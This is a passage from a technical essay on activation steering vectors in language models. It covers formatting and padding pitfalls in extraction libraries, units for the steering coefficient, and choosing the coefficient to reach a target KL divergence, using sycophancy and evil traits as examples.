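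Suffixes also determine the last token. By default, both members of a pair get the same suffix, as in the vgel.me experiment, but the user can instead supply suffixes in pairs, one for each side. The library's demonstration data contain 100 compliant openings, such as "Certainly! I can assist", and 100 refusals, such as "I must politely decline". If the code uses the last token of these two, part of the difference is between the words "assist" and "decline". Using many openings reduces this effect, but with only two or three, the vector would depend heavily on their final words.

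The IBM code can also mishandle text that the caller has already formatted with a chat template. Before applying its own template, the code inserts vertical bars into any start, end, padding or unknown-word token in an example, so that stray markers in the data don't act as real ones. In formatted text, this may break some of the existing template's markers and leave others intact. The code then wraps the whole string in a second template. The caller can prevent this by turning the library's template off.

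The persona-vector method is less sensitive to the end of the text because it averages over the response. If the code counts the two closing tokens as part of the response, they make up about 1.3% of the average for a 150-token response and two-thirds for a one-word reply. Averaging does not reduce the influence of the rest of the template, because every response token can still attend to the system prompt and the role labels.

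The libraries also compute the vector differently, so someone who switches library to test the effect of formatting may change the formula too. The steering-vectors package takes the mean difference by default, while the other two use PCA. According to the IBM library's change log, its PCA centring was fixed in July 2025 and its default method changed in August 2025. Lee recommends the new method for getting closer to the results in the accompanying paper, but the library's reference page still lists an older one as the default. The log dates these changes by month, not version number, so readers can't tell from "we used the default settings" which method produced the vector.

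bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, reports two problems with that library's PCA. One is the centring failure from the previous section, which here occurs when every pair has the same positive prompt, such as "Tell me about oceans", and a different negative one. At every layer, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the main direction of variation among the negative prompts. bamdad limits the claim to pairs with a constant positive.

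The other problem, which also affects ordinary pairs, is that repeng doesn't set a random seed. For models of the usual size, the PCA routine uses a randomised algorithm, so the same data give a different vector on each run. Vectors for strong concepts barely change, but for weak or abstract ones, bamdad found cosine similarities between runs as low as 0.52. This is one user's report, and bamdad submitted a fix with it, so later versions may behave differently. Anyone comparing vectors with and without a template should first train the same vector twice to see how much it varies between runs.

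### Padding and duplicated start tokens

Software usually runs several texts through a model at once and pads the shorter ones with filler tokens so that all have the same length. If the padding goes on the right, code that reads the last token gets a filler token for every text except the longest. Padding on the left avoids this because each text then ends with its own last token.

A common remedy uses the attention mask, a list with a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each filler token. The sum of the mask minus 1 is the position of the last real token, counting from zero, but only when the padding is on the right. For example, if the plain text "Only dessert? Yes" is padded on the right with two filler tokens, the mask is 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and the formula gives position 3, which is "Yes". If the padding is on the left, the mask is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the formula still gives position 3,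 which is now "dessert".

Neither error produces a warning, and the result still looks like a vector. The damage affects only the shorter texts in a batch. If sycophantic responses tend to be longer than candid ones, the software reads the wrong token mainly for the candid ones, and the vector includes this mistake along with the trait.

The steering-vectors package avoids the padding issue at its default batch size of 1, since a single text needs no padding, but its documentation doesn't describe how it handles padding in larger batches. According to its documentation, dialz, a library from Cardiff NLP, counts token positions among non-padding tokens only and uses the last one by default. With any library, a user can check whether padding affects the vector by training it once with a batch size of 1 and once with a larger one. The two vectors should be identical apart from rounding and any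 randomness in the PCA.

Start-of-text tokens cause a similar problem. Many tokenizers add one automatically, and some templates also write one into the string. If software formats the text first and tokenises it later with the usual settings, the model can receive two. The IBM dataset class returns formatted strings to be tokenised later, but whether a duplicate appears depends on the model. The Qwen2 template above, for example, writes no start token. Printing the first few token IDs of one example shows whether the token is duplicated.

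An extra start token in both members of a pair probably does little harm to a mean difference, because much of its effect cancels. It would matter more if only one of two compared runs had it. For example, the KL divergence between an unsteered model with one start token and a steered model with two would partly measure the effect of the extra token.

### Evidence on format

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how much a vector depends on the kind of text it comes from. They used OLMo-3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout training, and extracted vectors before chat training. The model doesn't yet follow system prompts at that stage, so they replaced the prompts of the persona-vector pipeline with text about a character called Alex. In the description format, the text describes Alex's character and asks what he would do in a situation. In the dialogue format he talks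 to another person, and in the narration format he appears in a story. They extracted a vector for evil from each format, plus one from all three combined, and tested every vector on every format.

The table shows how many points each vector added to the average evil score, which runs from 0 to 100. Without steering, the average was between 1.3 and 1.9.

| Source of the vector | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
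|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |
| All three | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 |

All the increases are statistically significant except the dialogue vector's increase on narration (p = 0.064). Matching a vector's training format to the test format gave no consistent advantage. The description vector did best on descriptions, but the dialogue vector did worst on dialogue, and the description vector did better than the narration vector on narration.

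The test format made a bigger difference than the extraction format. Averaged over the three single-format vectors, the increase was 21.9 points on dialogue, 9.2 on description and 5.4 on narration. Averaged over the three tests, it was 13.1 for the description vector, 10.4 for the dialogue vector and 13.0 for the narration vector. (The paper's own averages are slightly lower.) The increase was about four times as large on the dialogue test as on the narration test, but only about a fifth smaller with the worst extraction format than with the best. A reader comparing trait scores from two papers should probably look at how the test questions were posed before looking at how the vectors were extracted.

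This is still weak evidence about templates. None of the three formats has chat markers, and the comparison covers only one trait, evil, which is recognisable in any kind of text, while sycophancy needs someone to flatter. The increases also varied widely from answer to answer, with standard deviations between 18 and 35 points, and the significance tests compare each vector with no steering, not with the other vectors. The narration vector's lead over the dialogue vector on dialogue could therefore be partly due to chance. The study used coherence to filter the extraction texts and to limit the steering strength, but the comparison of formats includes no coherence scores, so the table wouldn't show whether one format's vector did more damage to the text.

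In another experiment, they extracted vectors from the base model's checkpoints using only plain text about Alex, then added them to the finished chat model in its own chat format. The vectors still worked, including some from very early in training whose cosine similarity with the vector from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. So a vector extracted without a template can still work under one, and a low cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't prove that one of them has lost the trait.

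The result only partly held on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model. Evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the chat version, although the impolite and sycophantic vectors mostly still worked. These experiments changed both the extraction text and the model, so they can't isolate the effect of the template.

### A test of the template alone

No published experiment appears to do so either, by extracting vectors from one chat model with and without its template, holding everything else fixed, and comparing how well they steer. The test would be cheap. A researcher would generate one set of sycophantic and candid responses, so that the words stay the same throughout, and then extract vectors in five ways:

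- plain text, last word of the reply
- templated text, last word of the reply
- templated text, last token of all
- plain text, average over the reply
- templated text, average over the reply

Comparing vectors taken at the last word of the reply in plain and templated text would isolate the effect of the surrounding context. Within templated text, comparing the vector at the last word with the one at the last token would isolate the effect of position. Repeating the run without the default system prompt would separate its effect from that of the template's markers. Comparing vectors from two random halves of the data would show how much disagreement to expect from noise alone. A cosine similarity of 0.8 between formats is little evidence that format matters if the two halves also agree only at 0.8.

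The early OLMo vectors show that similarity isn't enough, so the researcher would also have to steer with each vector. The vectors will probably differ in length, so the researcher should compare them at the same change in output, alongside a random direction, and score the steered outputs for both sycophancy and coherence. The test would need at least two models, one whose template labels the assistant's turn and one whose template doesn't.

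I would expect position to matter most for code that reads a single token, and the averages to agree fairly well.

 

### When extraction, calibration and use have different formats

A vector goes through three stages: extraction, calibration (where the researcher chooses α to reach a target KL divergence) and use. Each stage can have its own format, and library defaults make it easy to mix formats by accident. For example, the IBM dataset class leaves out the generation prompt, while *CAST*, a notebook for another IBM toolkit, includes it when the model answers. A vector trained with the dataset class and applied as in the notebook would be extracted from text without an assistant label but applied to text with one.

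System prompts can differ in the same way. During persona-vector extraction, an instruction to be sycophantic or candid occupies the system turn, so Qwen2's default, "You are a helpful assistant.", never appears. If the user later steers the model without a system prompt, the template inserts that default. Nobody knows whether this changes the vector's effect much, but a user can check by testing with and without the sentence.

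If α is calibrated on text in a different format from the one used in deployment, the steering strength will be affected even if the direction is perfect. KL divergence depends on the model's probabilities before steering, and a template changes those. An α that produces 0.05 nats per token on plain web text might produce 0.02 or 0.12 in a chat, and no general rule predicts which. The steered and unsteered runs also need the same format, or the KL divergence will include the effect of the template.

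Template markers can also distort the average KL divergence. After the word "assistant" in the Qwen2 template, a line break is almost certain with or without steering, so the KL divergence there is close to zero. Suppose a reply has 20 tokens with an average of 0.06 nats, and the calculation also includes 10 marker positions at zero. The average falls to 0.04 nats, and a researcher aiming for 0.06 would raise α. Averaging only over the reply tokens avoids this problem.

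The template also changes which tokens receive the vector. According to steering-vectors' *Advanced usage*, the package steers every input token by default, which in a chat includes the role markers and the system prompt. The package also accepts a minimum position, but this is a fixed count from the start of the text. A minimum of 10, counting from zero, would skip the whole plain-text example above, but in the templated version steering would begin at the line break after the default system prompt, before the user's message.

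### Settings to report

A paper that uses a steering vector should give:

- the library and the exact commit, or the code itself if the researchers copied and changed it
- the model's chat template, any system prompt (including a default one) and whether the text included a generation prompt
- one complete contrastive pair as the model received it, with token IDs
- the token or tokens that supplied the activation
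- the batch size, the padding side and the number of start tokens
- the extraction method, any centring or rescaling, and the random seed
- the format at extraction, calibration and use, and the positions included in the KL average

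## What the steering coefficient measures

The coefficient α multiplies the steering vector v, so its effect depends on the length of v. Doubling the length of v and halving α gives the same αv, and therefore the same steered model. The effect also depends on the size of the activation h to which αv is added. This size is the norm ‖h‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of h.

Suppose an activation at layer 10 is (0, 10), which has a norm of 10. Two researchers extract a sycophancy vector from different contrastive pairs and get (0.5, 0) and (2, 0). Both report steering with α = 4. The first vector adds (2, 0), or 20% of the activation's norm, and turns the activation 11° towards the sycophancy direction. The second adds (8, 0), or 80% of the norm, and turns it 39°. If the activation at layer 20 were (0, 40), the second vector would still add (8, 0), but this would be only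 20% of the norm.

Researchers use several units to make α easier to interpret:

| Unit | Steered activation | What a given setting holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw multiplier | h + αv | Number of copies of the extracted vector |
| Unit-length vector | h + αv̂ | Distance moved |
| Norm fraction | h + αr(ℓ)v̂ | Distance as a share of the layer's typical norm |
| Class gap | h + α(μ⁺ − μ⁻)v̂ | Distance in gaps between the trait and non-trait averages |
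| Rotation | ‖h‖(γv̂ + √(1 − γ²)u) | Final angle to the trait direction |

Here v̂ is v divided by its length, r(ℓ) is the typical activation norm at layer ℓ, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean positions of trait and non-trait activations along v̂. In the last row, u is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to v̂, and γ is the target cosine similarity with v̂.

### Raw multipliers and unit-length vectors

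*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) defends the raw multiplier for mean-difference vectors, arguing that these vectors already have a suitable length, so a multiplier of 1 has "the same semantic meaning" across layers and concepts.

The argument fails when the extraction prompts change. Tan and colleagues also extracted vectors for one behaviour under several system and user prompts, and noted that a vector could seem to steer better just because it was longer. They therefore rescaled each vector to the length of the one from the baseline prompt:

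v′ = v · ‖v(baseline)‖ / ‖v‖

This makes the comparison fairer, but, like scaling to length one, it can magnify the noise in a short vector.

A multiplier of 1 doesn't have a consistent effect on behaviour. Tan and colleagues steered two chat models on 40 multiple-choice datasets, and on several datasets the vector shifted behaviour in the wrong direction for almost half of the inputs. No choice of unit for α can fix this, because the same positive α has opposite effects on different inputs.

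Scaling the steering vector to length one makes α the distance the activation moves, but the same distance is a relatively larger change when activations are smaller. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports mean activation norms of about 1,577 for its Qwen model, 772 for Gemma and 35 for Llama at the steered layers. A step of length 10 is therefore 0.6% of the norm in Qwen, 1.3% in Gemma and 29% in Llama. Such differences may partly explain why Sharma and colleagues' unit-length sycophancy vectors made Mistral unusable at α = 6 but left Qwen usable at α = 30.

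*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) gives all the vectors at a layer the same length m and reports both α and a relative strength, η = |α|m/r. For the two vectors in the opening example, η is 0.2 and 0.8.

### Fractions of the activation norm

Some researchers build the norm into the coefficient instead of reporting it afterwards. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) multiplies a unit-length vector by a fraction of the layer's norm, because norms grow with model size. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own norm and tests fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It claims that the fraction has the same meaning at every layer and in every model. This is true of relative length, since a fraction of 0.2 always adds a vector one-fifth as long as the activation. But the effect on the text can still differ, because later layers may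 respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another.

An informal version of the rule sets the push at each layer to the mean activation norm divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in an activation, because a random unit vector typically overlaps with an activation by about that much. The push is then 1/√d of the mean norm at every layer, but this fraction depends on the model's width. It is 2.5% for a width of 1,600 and 1.25% for a width of 6,400, and there is no guarantee that the wider model needs only half the relative push.

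A layer average also depends on which tokens are included. The Qwen figure of 1,577 in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* is the mean norm over all prompt tokens, including those from the chat template. Tokens in the model's replies had a mean norm of only about 840, so a push of 1,000 was about 119% of the norm rather than 63%. Based on the prompt average, the push should have increased the norm by about 18%, but the measured increase was 57%.

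In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured how much norms vary within a layer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation was 7.2% of the mean for the last prompt token and 11.0% for generated tokens, but 478.8% for all prompt tokens together. In the Qwen and Llama models, the first prompt token can have an enormous norm, which distorts any average that includes it. Averaging over generated tokens is safer for a vector that acts during generation, but it isn't always enough, since their standard deviation was 21.1% of the mean in Gemma 2 9B and 89.6% in Llama 3.1 8B without chat training.

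### Gaps between averages

A norm fraction doesn't indicate how far apart trait and non-trait activations normally are. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with a vector for fear, measures steering strength in units of that distance. At the three layers it considers, activation norms were about 244 to 391, while the average difference between activations for frightening and neutral scenes had a length of 33 to 59. Adding one activation norm would therefore have moved the activations about seven times as far as that difference and, according to the paper, would probably have produced degenerate text. This is a reason not to set the norm fraction to 1, but a fraction of about one-seventh would move the activations about as far as the average difference.

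In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to honesty and compassion. They find v̂ with a classifier and multiply it by the gap between the two groups' averages along v̂, so α = 1 moves an activation by one gap. With a mean-difference vector, the gap is the vector's length, so the raw multiplier is already measured in gaps. Tan and colleagues probably consider a multiplier of 1 comparable across concepts in this sense.

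However, the size of the gap depends on the texts. If one researcher's sycophantic responses are mildly agreeable and another's are blatant flattery, the second gap will probably be larger. This could explain the vectors (0.5, 0) and (2, 0) in the opening example, where adding one gap would move the second researcher's model four times as far. The result also depends on where the model starts. If it is already halfway between the candid and sycophantic averages, adding one gap moves it half a gap past the sycophantic average.

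The meaning of α also changes with the steering rule. Herbster and colleagues compare fixed addition with two rules that adjust the push to each token's position along v̂. One moves the token to a target α standard deviations beyond the honest average. The other moves it towards its mirror image across the classifier's boundary, with α = 1 giving a full reflection. Suppose the dishonest and honest averages are at 2 and 10, the honest standard deviation is 1.5, the boundary is at 6 and a token starts at 3. Its final position would be:

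| α | Fixed addition | Target position | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 11 | 11.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 19 | 13 | 15 |

At α = 0, fixed addition and mirroring leave the token alone, but the target rule still moves it by 7.

### Angles of rotation

Rotation turns the activation towards the trait direction without changing its norm. With a target cosine of 0.6, the activation (0, 10) becomes (6, 8), which still has a norm of 10. Addition can reach the same angle if α varies from token to token. For a unit-length vector and a token whose current cosine is c, Aparin and Gaintseva derive

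α = ‖h‖ · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

An activation of (0, 10) needs α = 7.5 to reach a cosine of 0.6 with the steering vector. The steered activation is then (7.5, 10), whose norm is 12.5. An activation of (0, 20) needs α = 15 to reach the same cosine, and with α = 7.5 it would reach only 0.35. A fixed α therefore rotates activations with larger norms less.

A fixed cosine target can also weaken the trait it is meant to strengthen. If a token's activation already has a cosine of 0.4 with the sycophancy direction, a target of 0.3 gives a negative α and makes the activation less sycophantic. Rotating every token's activation by the same number of degrees avoids this, but leaves the activations at different angles to the sycophancy direction.

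Papers that use angles don't always convert every method to them. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares rotation methods over angles from 0° to 180°, but it varies the additive method's coefficient in raw units, from −10 to 10.

### Experiments on angle and norm

Rotation makes sense if an activation encodes the trait in its direction and not in its norm. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used one dataset for truthfulness, one for toxicity and two for sentiment, but none for personality traits.

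They trained simple classifiers on the full activations, on activations scaled to length one, and on the norms alone. Removing the norm changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points across the 28 combinations of model and dataset. On one sentiment dataset, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.5% with full activations and 92.4% with scaled ones. The norm alone gave accuracies between 45.2% and 57.9%, close to guessing. This is good evidence that classifiers can read these concepts from the direction of the activations, but the result may not carry over to steering.

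They steered each model by rotating activations at a layer three-quarters of the way through it and then multiplying the norm by a factor β. They measured damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on Wikipedia text. The table gives perplexity relative to the unsteered model and the change in task score in percentage points.

| Target cosine | Perplexity ratio, β = 1 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
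|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At a cosine of 0.7, the larger norm cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, with a reduction in all 70 test splits. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that steering needs two settings, an angle for the concept and a norm for stability. But even with the larger norm, perplexity rose 84-fold, so the model was still badly damaged. At a cosine of 0.3, where rotation had already achieved most of its task gain, the norm made almost no difference. The practical case for a second setting is therefore weaker than the factor of 1.8 suggests.

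They suggest that a larger norm leaves more room for information other than the concept. Rotating a perpendicular activation to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks the part unrelated to the concept to 71% of its original length, and setting β to 1.2 restores it to 86%. Addition leaves that part at full length and increases the total norm by 40%, which fits their finding that addition did less damage than rotation at the same high cosine.

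Their test of addition with a single fixed α complicates this. The versions with and without shrinking the result back to its original norm again differ only in norm, yet their perplexities stayed close. The first token might explain the discrepancy. Its norm is so large that a fixed α barely rotates it, while a fixed target cosine rotates it as far as any other token.

### Measuring strength by the rise in loss

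All of these units describe the change to the model's activations, not its effect on the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) predicts that the probability of a concept follows an S-shaped curve as α grows, and finds this pattern for depression, joy and evil when a judge model rates the responses.

A unit of steering strength based on the model's output can use cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p over a text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Conmy and Nanda used the loss on pretraining text to check how much anger and wedding vectors damaged GPT-2 XL at different coefficients.

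Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used the loss to set α. Their method, SAE-TS, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. They trained a predictor of how any steering vector would change the features in text generated by Gemma 2 2B. The training data were the effects of 50,000 vectors, some of which needed a much larger α than others to have a large impact. They therefore scaled each vector until the loss was 0.5 above the unsteered model's, which multiplies perplexity by 1.65 if the loss uses natural logarithms.

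Chalnev and colleagues applied the equal-loss rule to the training data, but for the final comparison of methods they tried a range of coefficients and compared the best scores. Most of their nine targets were topics or emotions, such as weddings and anger, and the models had no chat training. The paper is an early example of setting α by its effect on the output, but it provides little evidence about personality traits. It also doesn't specify which text to measure the loss on, and that choice can change the result completely.

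### When the rise in loss equals KL divergence

Let P be the unsteered model's next-token distribution and Q the steered model's. If the next token is i, steering raises the loss by

−ln Q(i) − (−ln P(i)) = ln(P(i) / Q(i))

If the unsteered model generated the text, token i appears with probability P(i), so the expected rise is

Σ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i)) = KL(P‖Q)

This is the KL divergence from the first section, with the unsteered model as the first argument. If the tokens come from some other distribution D, the expected rise is instead

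Σ D(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i)) = KL(D‖Q) − KL(D‖P)

This measures how much worse the steered model fits the text than the unsteered model does. It is negative if steering brings the model closer to how the text's author writes. The table shows the expected rise in loss for four sources of text, two of them invented writers, in the earlier dessert example.

| Source of the next token | While | I | That | Expected rise in loss |
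|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.085 |
| Steered model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.092 |
| Cautious writer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.262 |
| Agreeable writer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.269 |

The steering is the same in every row, and KL(P‖Q) is always 0.085. But a researcher who measured loss on the cautious writer's text would think the change was three times as large, and one who used the agreeable writer's text would think steering had improved the model. For the same reason, a perplexity ratio on Wikipedia text doesn't convert directly into a KL divergence.

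To compute KL(P‖Q) over a whole reply, the earlier tokens must also come from the unsteered model. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the opposite order, KL(Q‖P), and writes it as a sum of per-token divergences averaged over text from the steered model. This version is harder to optimise because that text changes whenever the steering changes. With KL(P‖Q), the researcher can generate the replies once and reuse them for every α.

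The equality also requires sampling tokens from the model's full distribution, without a lowered temperature or a cut-off for unlikely tokens. If the software always picked the most likely token, the dessert reply would always start with "While", and the rise in loss would be 0.336 instead of 0.085.

Even with correct sampling, the rise in loss is a noisy estimate of the KL divergence. In the dessert example, the rise is 0.336 for "While", −0.405 for "I" and −0.693 for "That", with a standard deviation of 0.39. Estimating the average of 0.085 to within about 10% (one standard error) would take roughly 2,100 independent samples. Summing over the whole vocabulary at each position gives the exact divergence there and removes this source of noise. This method also works on text from any author, because the text is used only as context, not to weight the next tokens. Kaneko and colleagues compare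 the two distributions this way on fixed texts and interpolate in log α to reach their target.

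## Choosing the coefficient to reach a target KL divergence

Once steering strength is measured at the output, choosing α becomes a search. The researcher picks a target KL divergence, κ, such as 0.05 nats per token, and looks for the coefficient that produces it. The search needs one number for each α:

D(α) = (1/N) Σ KL(P(c) ‖ Q(c, α))

Here c is a context, meaning all the text before one token position. P(c) is the unsteered model's next-token distribution in that context, and Q(c, α) is the steered model's. The sum runs over the N contexts in a calibration set. For example, 100 replies of 200 tokens each give 20,000 contexts, so D(α) is the average of 20,000 KL divergences.

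Kaneko and colleagues define D(α) this way, but they take P from the model with their sparse recoding of the activations in place, because the recoding changes the output even when α is 0. They report the effect of the recoding separately. This adjustment is unnecessary when the software only adds αv, because setting α to 0 then gives the original model.

### Choices inside the average

Two researchers who report κ = 0.05 can have steered by very different amounts, because D(α) depends on how they define the average.

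The order of the distributions matters most when steering makes a rare word common, which is often the aim. Suppose the unsteered model opens a reply with "Brilliant" with probability 0.001, and steering raises that token's logit by 5 relative to all the others, so its probability becomes 0.129. KL(P‖Q) is then 0.13 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 0.51 nats. Because KL(Q‖P) is more sensitive to this kind of change, it is better for detecting gibberish, but it also rises when steering brings out a trait the model rarely shows.

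The choice of calibration texts affects α because the same change in logits can produce a much smaller KL divergence when one token is already nearly certain. Suppose a context has only two plausible next tokens, and steering raises one token's logit by 1 relative to the other. If the two were equally likely before steering, KL(P‖Q) is 0.12 nats. If the raised token started at 1%, KL(P‖Q) is 0.007 nats. Code and quotations contain many positions where one token is nearly certain, and open-ended advice contains fewer. Calibrating on code therefore tends to give a larger α than calibrating on advice, for the same vector and the same κ.

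Kaneko and colleagues calibrated the coefficient separately for each task. For sentiment they used sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and for truthfulness they used TruthfulQA questions with candidate answers. They did not use these texts to build the vectors or to run the final test. Plain text was a reasonable choice because they used base models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, but calibrating a chat model requires conversations in its own template.

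For a trait such as sycophancy, the researcher must also decide whether the prompts should invite the trait. D(α) includes the change the researcher wants when the prompts ask for praise, but it mostly measures side effects when they ask the model to convert units or fix a spreadsheet, since these requests leave little room for sycophancy. Both measurements are useful, and a researcher could set α on one set of prompts and report D(α) on the other. But a researcher who calibrates on prompts that make the method look good should not describe the result as a general limit on how far the model has moved.

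Long texts can also dominate the average. Suppose one reply has 400 tokens with a mean KL divergence of 0.02, and another has 50 tokens with a mean of 0.10. Averaging over all 450 tokens gives 0.029, while averaging the two replies' means gives 0.06. D(α), as defined above, averages over tokens. Averaging the replies' means is defensible if short replies matter as much to users as long ones, but the result isn't interchangeable with D(α).

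### Fixed texts and averages

Teacher forcing means scoring the model's predictions on a fixed text instead of letting it generate its own. It suits this search because it tests every α on the same contexts, so differences in D(α) come from α and not from sampling noise.

The drawback of measuring KL divergence on fixed contexts is that they contain none of the steered model's own text. Weak steering that looks harmless on ordinary replies could still lead the model into a loop once its own odd phrases build up in the context. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* partly addresses this with a proof. It adds its vectors just before the output matrix and penalises them with a quadratic estimate of the KL divergence, computed on contexts from the unsteered model. For a response of fixed length, the gradient of this penalty matches the gradient of the full KL divergence on steered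 text, up to an error that shrinks with the square of the steering. Fixed contexts are therefore a good substitute when the steering is weak, but the proof gives no such assurance for strong steering, where a researcher would most want it.

After choosing α, the researcher can check it directly with little compute by generating replies with the steered model, running both models over them and computing the same average. A value much higher than κ suggests that the steered text leads to contexts where the two models' predictions differ more. The value can also be lower than κ, because after an effusive opening even the unsteered model is likely to keep agreeing with the user, so the two models may differ less than they did at the first word.

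The mean KL divergence, D(α), also doesn't show how the change is spread across positions. For example, one vector might give a KL divergence of 0.05 at every position, while another gives 0.01 at 90% of positions and 0.41 at the rest. Both have a D(α) of 0.05, but their 95th percentiles are 0.05 and 0.41. A researcher who worries about occasional large jumps can run the same search with the 95th percentile instead of the mean.

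The cost of this rule is that it may suppress the trait itself. In the dessert example, much of the outcome depends on whether the reply opens with "While" or something more agreeable. If a trait shows up mainly through a few such decisions, those positions will have the largest KL divergences, and a strict percentile limit will cap them first. Percentiles also need more data than means, because few positions lie in the tail. It seems better to set α by the mean and report a high percentile alongside it. (A limit enforced at each token is a different technique, since it makes α vary within a reply.)

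### The search

Kaneko and colleagues fixed their targets of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 nats per token before looking at any test scores, and chose values that every method in the comparison could reach. Their main results use 0.05. They searched separately for each method, task, direction and random seed. With a final check added, the procedure is:

1. Fix the calibration contexts and compute P for each of them.
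2. Measure D(α) on a logarithmic grid, such as α = 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8.
3. If the grid doesn't bracket every target, with one value of D below it and one above, extend the grid. Stop if α reaches a preset limit beyond which the computation is no longer numerically stable.
4. For each target κ, take the neighbouring grid points on either side of it and interpolate in ln α.
5. Measure D at the new α. If it misses the target by more than, say, 5%, use the new point as one end of the bracket and interpolate again.
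6. Repeat the search for negative coefficients.

The interpolation formula, with "lo" and "hi" for the two neighbours, is

ln α = ln α(lo) + (κ − D(lo)) / (D(hi) − D(lo)) × (ln α(hi) − ln α(lo))

Suppose a sycophancy vector gives D = 0.016 at α = 2 and D = 0.07 at α = 4, and the target is 0.05. The target is 0.034/0.054, or about 0.63, of the way from the lower D to the higher one, so α is 2 × 2^0.63, or about 3.1.

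Kaneko and colleagues' description ends before step 5. When D curves upwards between grid points, as it normally does, a straight line between them lies above the true curve, so the interpolated α is too small. If D follows a power law through the two measured points, D at α = 3.1 is only 0.041, nearly a fifth below the target. The error grows with the grid spacing. If D grows with the square of α, grid points a factor of 2 apart can leave the result up to 21% below the target, compared with at most 2.5% for points a factor of 1.25 apart. In a comparison of methods, these errors would make "matched" KL divergences differ by a few percent or more, depending on where each method's grid points fell.

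The obvious alternative is bisection, which tries the middle of the bracket on a logarithmic scale, keeps the half that contains the target, and repeats. The table compares the two methods on the same invented power law, starting from the bracket 2 to 4.

| Extra run | Interpolation: α | Interpolation: D(α) | Bisection: α | Bisection: D(α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.10 | 0.041 | 2.83 | 0.033 |
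| 2 | 3.36 | 0.048 | 3.36 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 3.41 | 0.050 | 3.67 | 0.058 |

Interpolation reaches the target in three runs. Bisection gets close on its second guess by chance and then overshoots, because it uses only whether D is above or below the target, not by how much. It needs six halvings to narrow this bracket to about 1%, but it halves the bracket on every run whatever the shape of the curve. Interpolating in both ln α and ln D would work better than either method here, giving 3.4 on the first try, because a power law is a straight line on those axes.

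The grid is useful even if the researcher finishes with bisection, because one set of runs serves all three targets and shows whether D(α) rises steadily. Suppose D is 0.03 at α = 2, 0.06 at 4, 0.045 at 8 and 0.09 at 16. D then crosses 0.05 three times, so three different models have a KL divergence of 0.05. Bisection between 2 and 16 would find only one of them and give no sign of the others. The crossing nearest zero is the sensible choice, because the others change the activations more for the same average change in output.

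If each logit shifts in proportion to α, D can't fall as α grows. Its slope is then the average shift under the steered distribution minus the average under the unsteered one, which can't be negative because steering moves probability towards the tokens with larger shifts. A dip in D therefore shows that the later layers are responding nonlinearly, so it's worth reading some outputs before trusting the coefficient.

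D can also level off as α grows. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that when the vector is added at every position, the logits of a standard transformer approach a fixed limit. This happens because the model rescales its activations before the output matrix, so once αv dominates them, only its direction affects the logits. The model then makes the same prediction for every prompt. No α can reach a target above this plateau, so without a limit in step 3 the search would widen the grid forever.

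Two quick checks catch most implementation errors. D(0) should be zero, and if it isn't, the steered and unsteered runs probably differ in their template or start tokens. The researcher should also check that the logits are computed in 32-bit precision. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding alone can add around 0.001 nats to D, a tenth of the smallest target above.

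### The small-α law

For weak steering, the KL divergence grows with the square of α. The derivation shows which vectors have a large effect on the output.

Let y be the unsteered logits and δ the shift that steering causes. Write g(y) for ln Σ exp(y(i)), so that softmax gives ln p(i) = y(i) − g(y). Subtracting the steered log-probability from the unsteered one gives g(y + δ) − g(y) − δ(i), and averaging over tokens with weights p(i) gives

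KL(P‖Q) = g(y + δ) − g(y) − Σ p(i) δ(i)

This is exact. For a small δ, expand g to second order. Its first derivatives are the probabilities p, and its matrix of second derivatives is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first-order part of the expansion is Σ p(i) δ(i), which cancels the last term above. What remains is

KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δ

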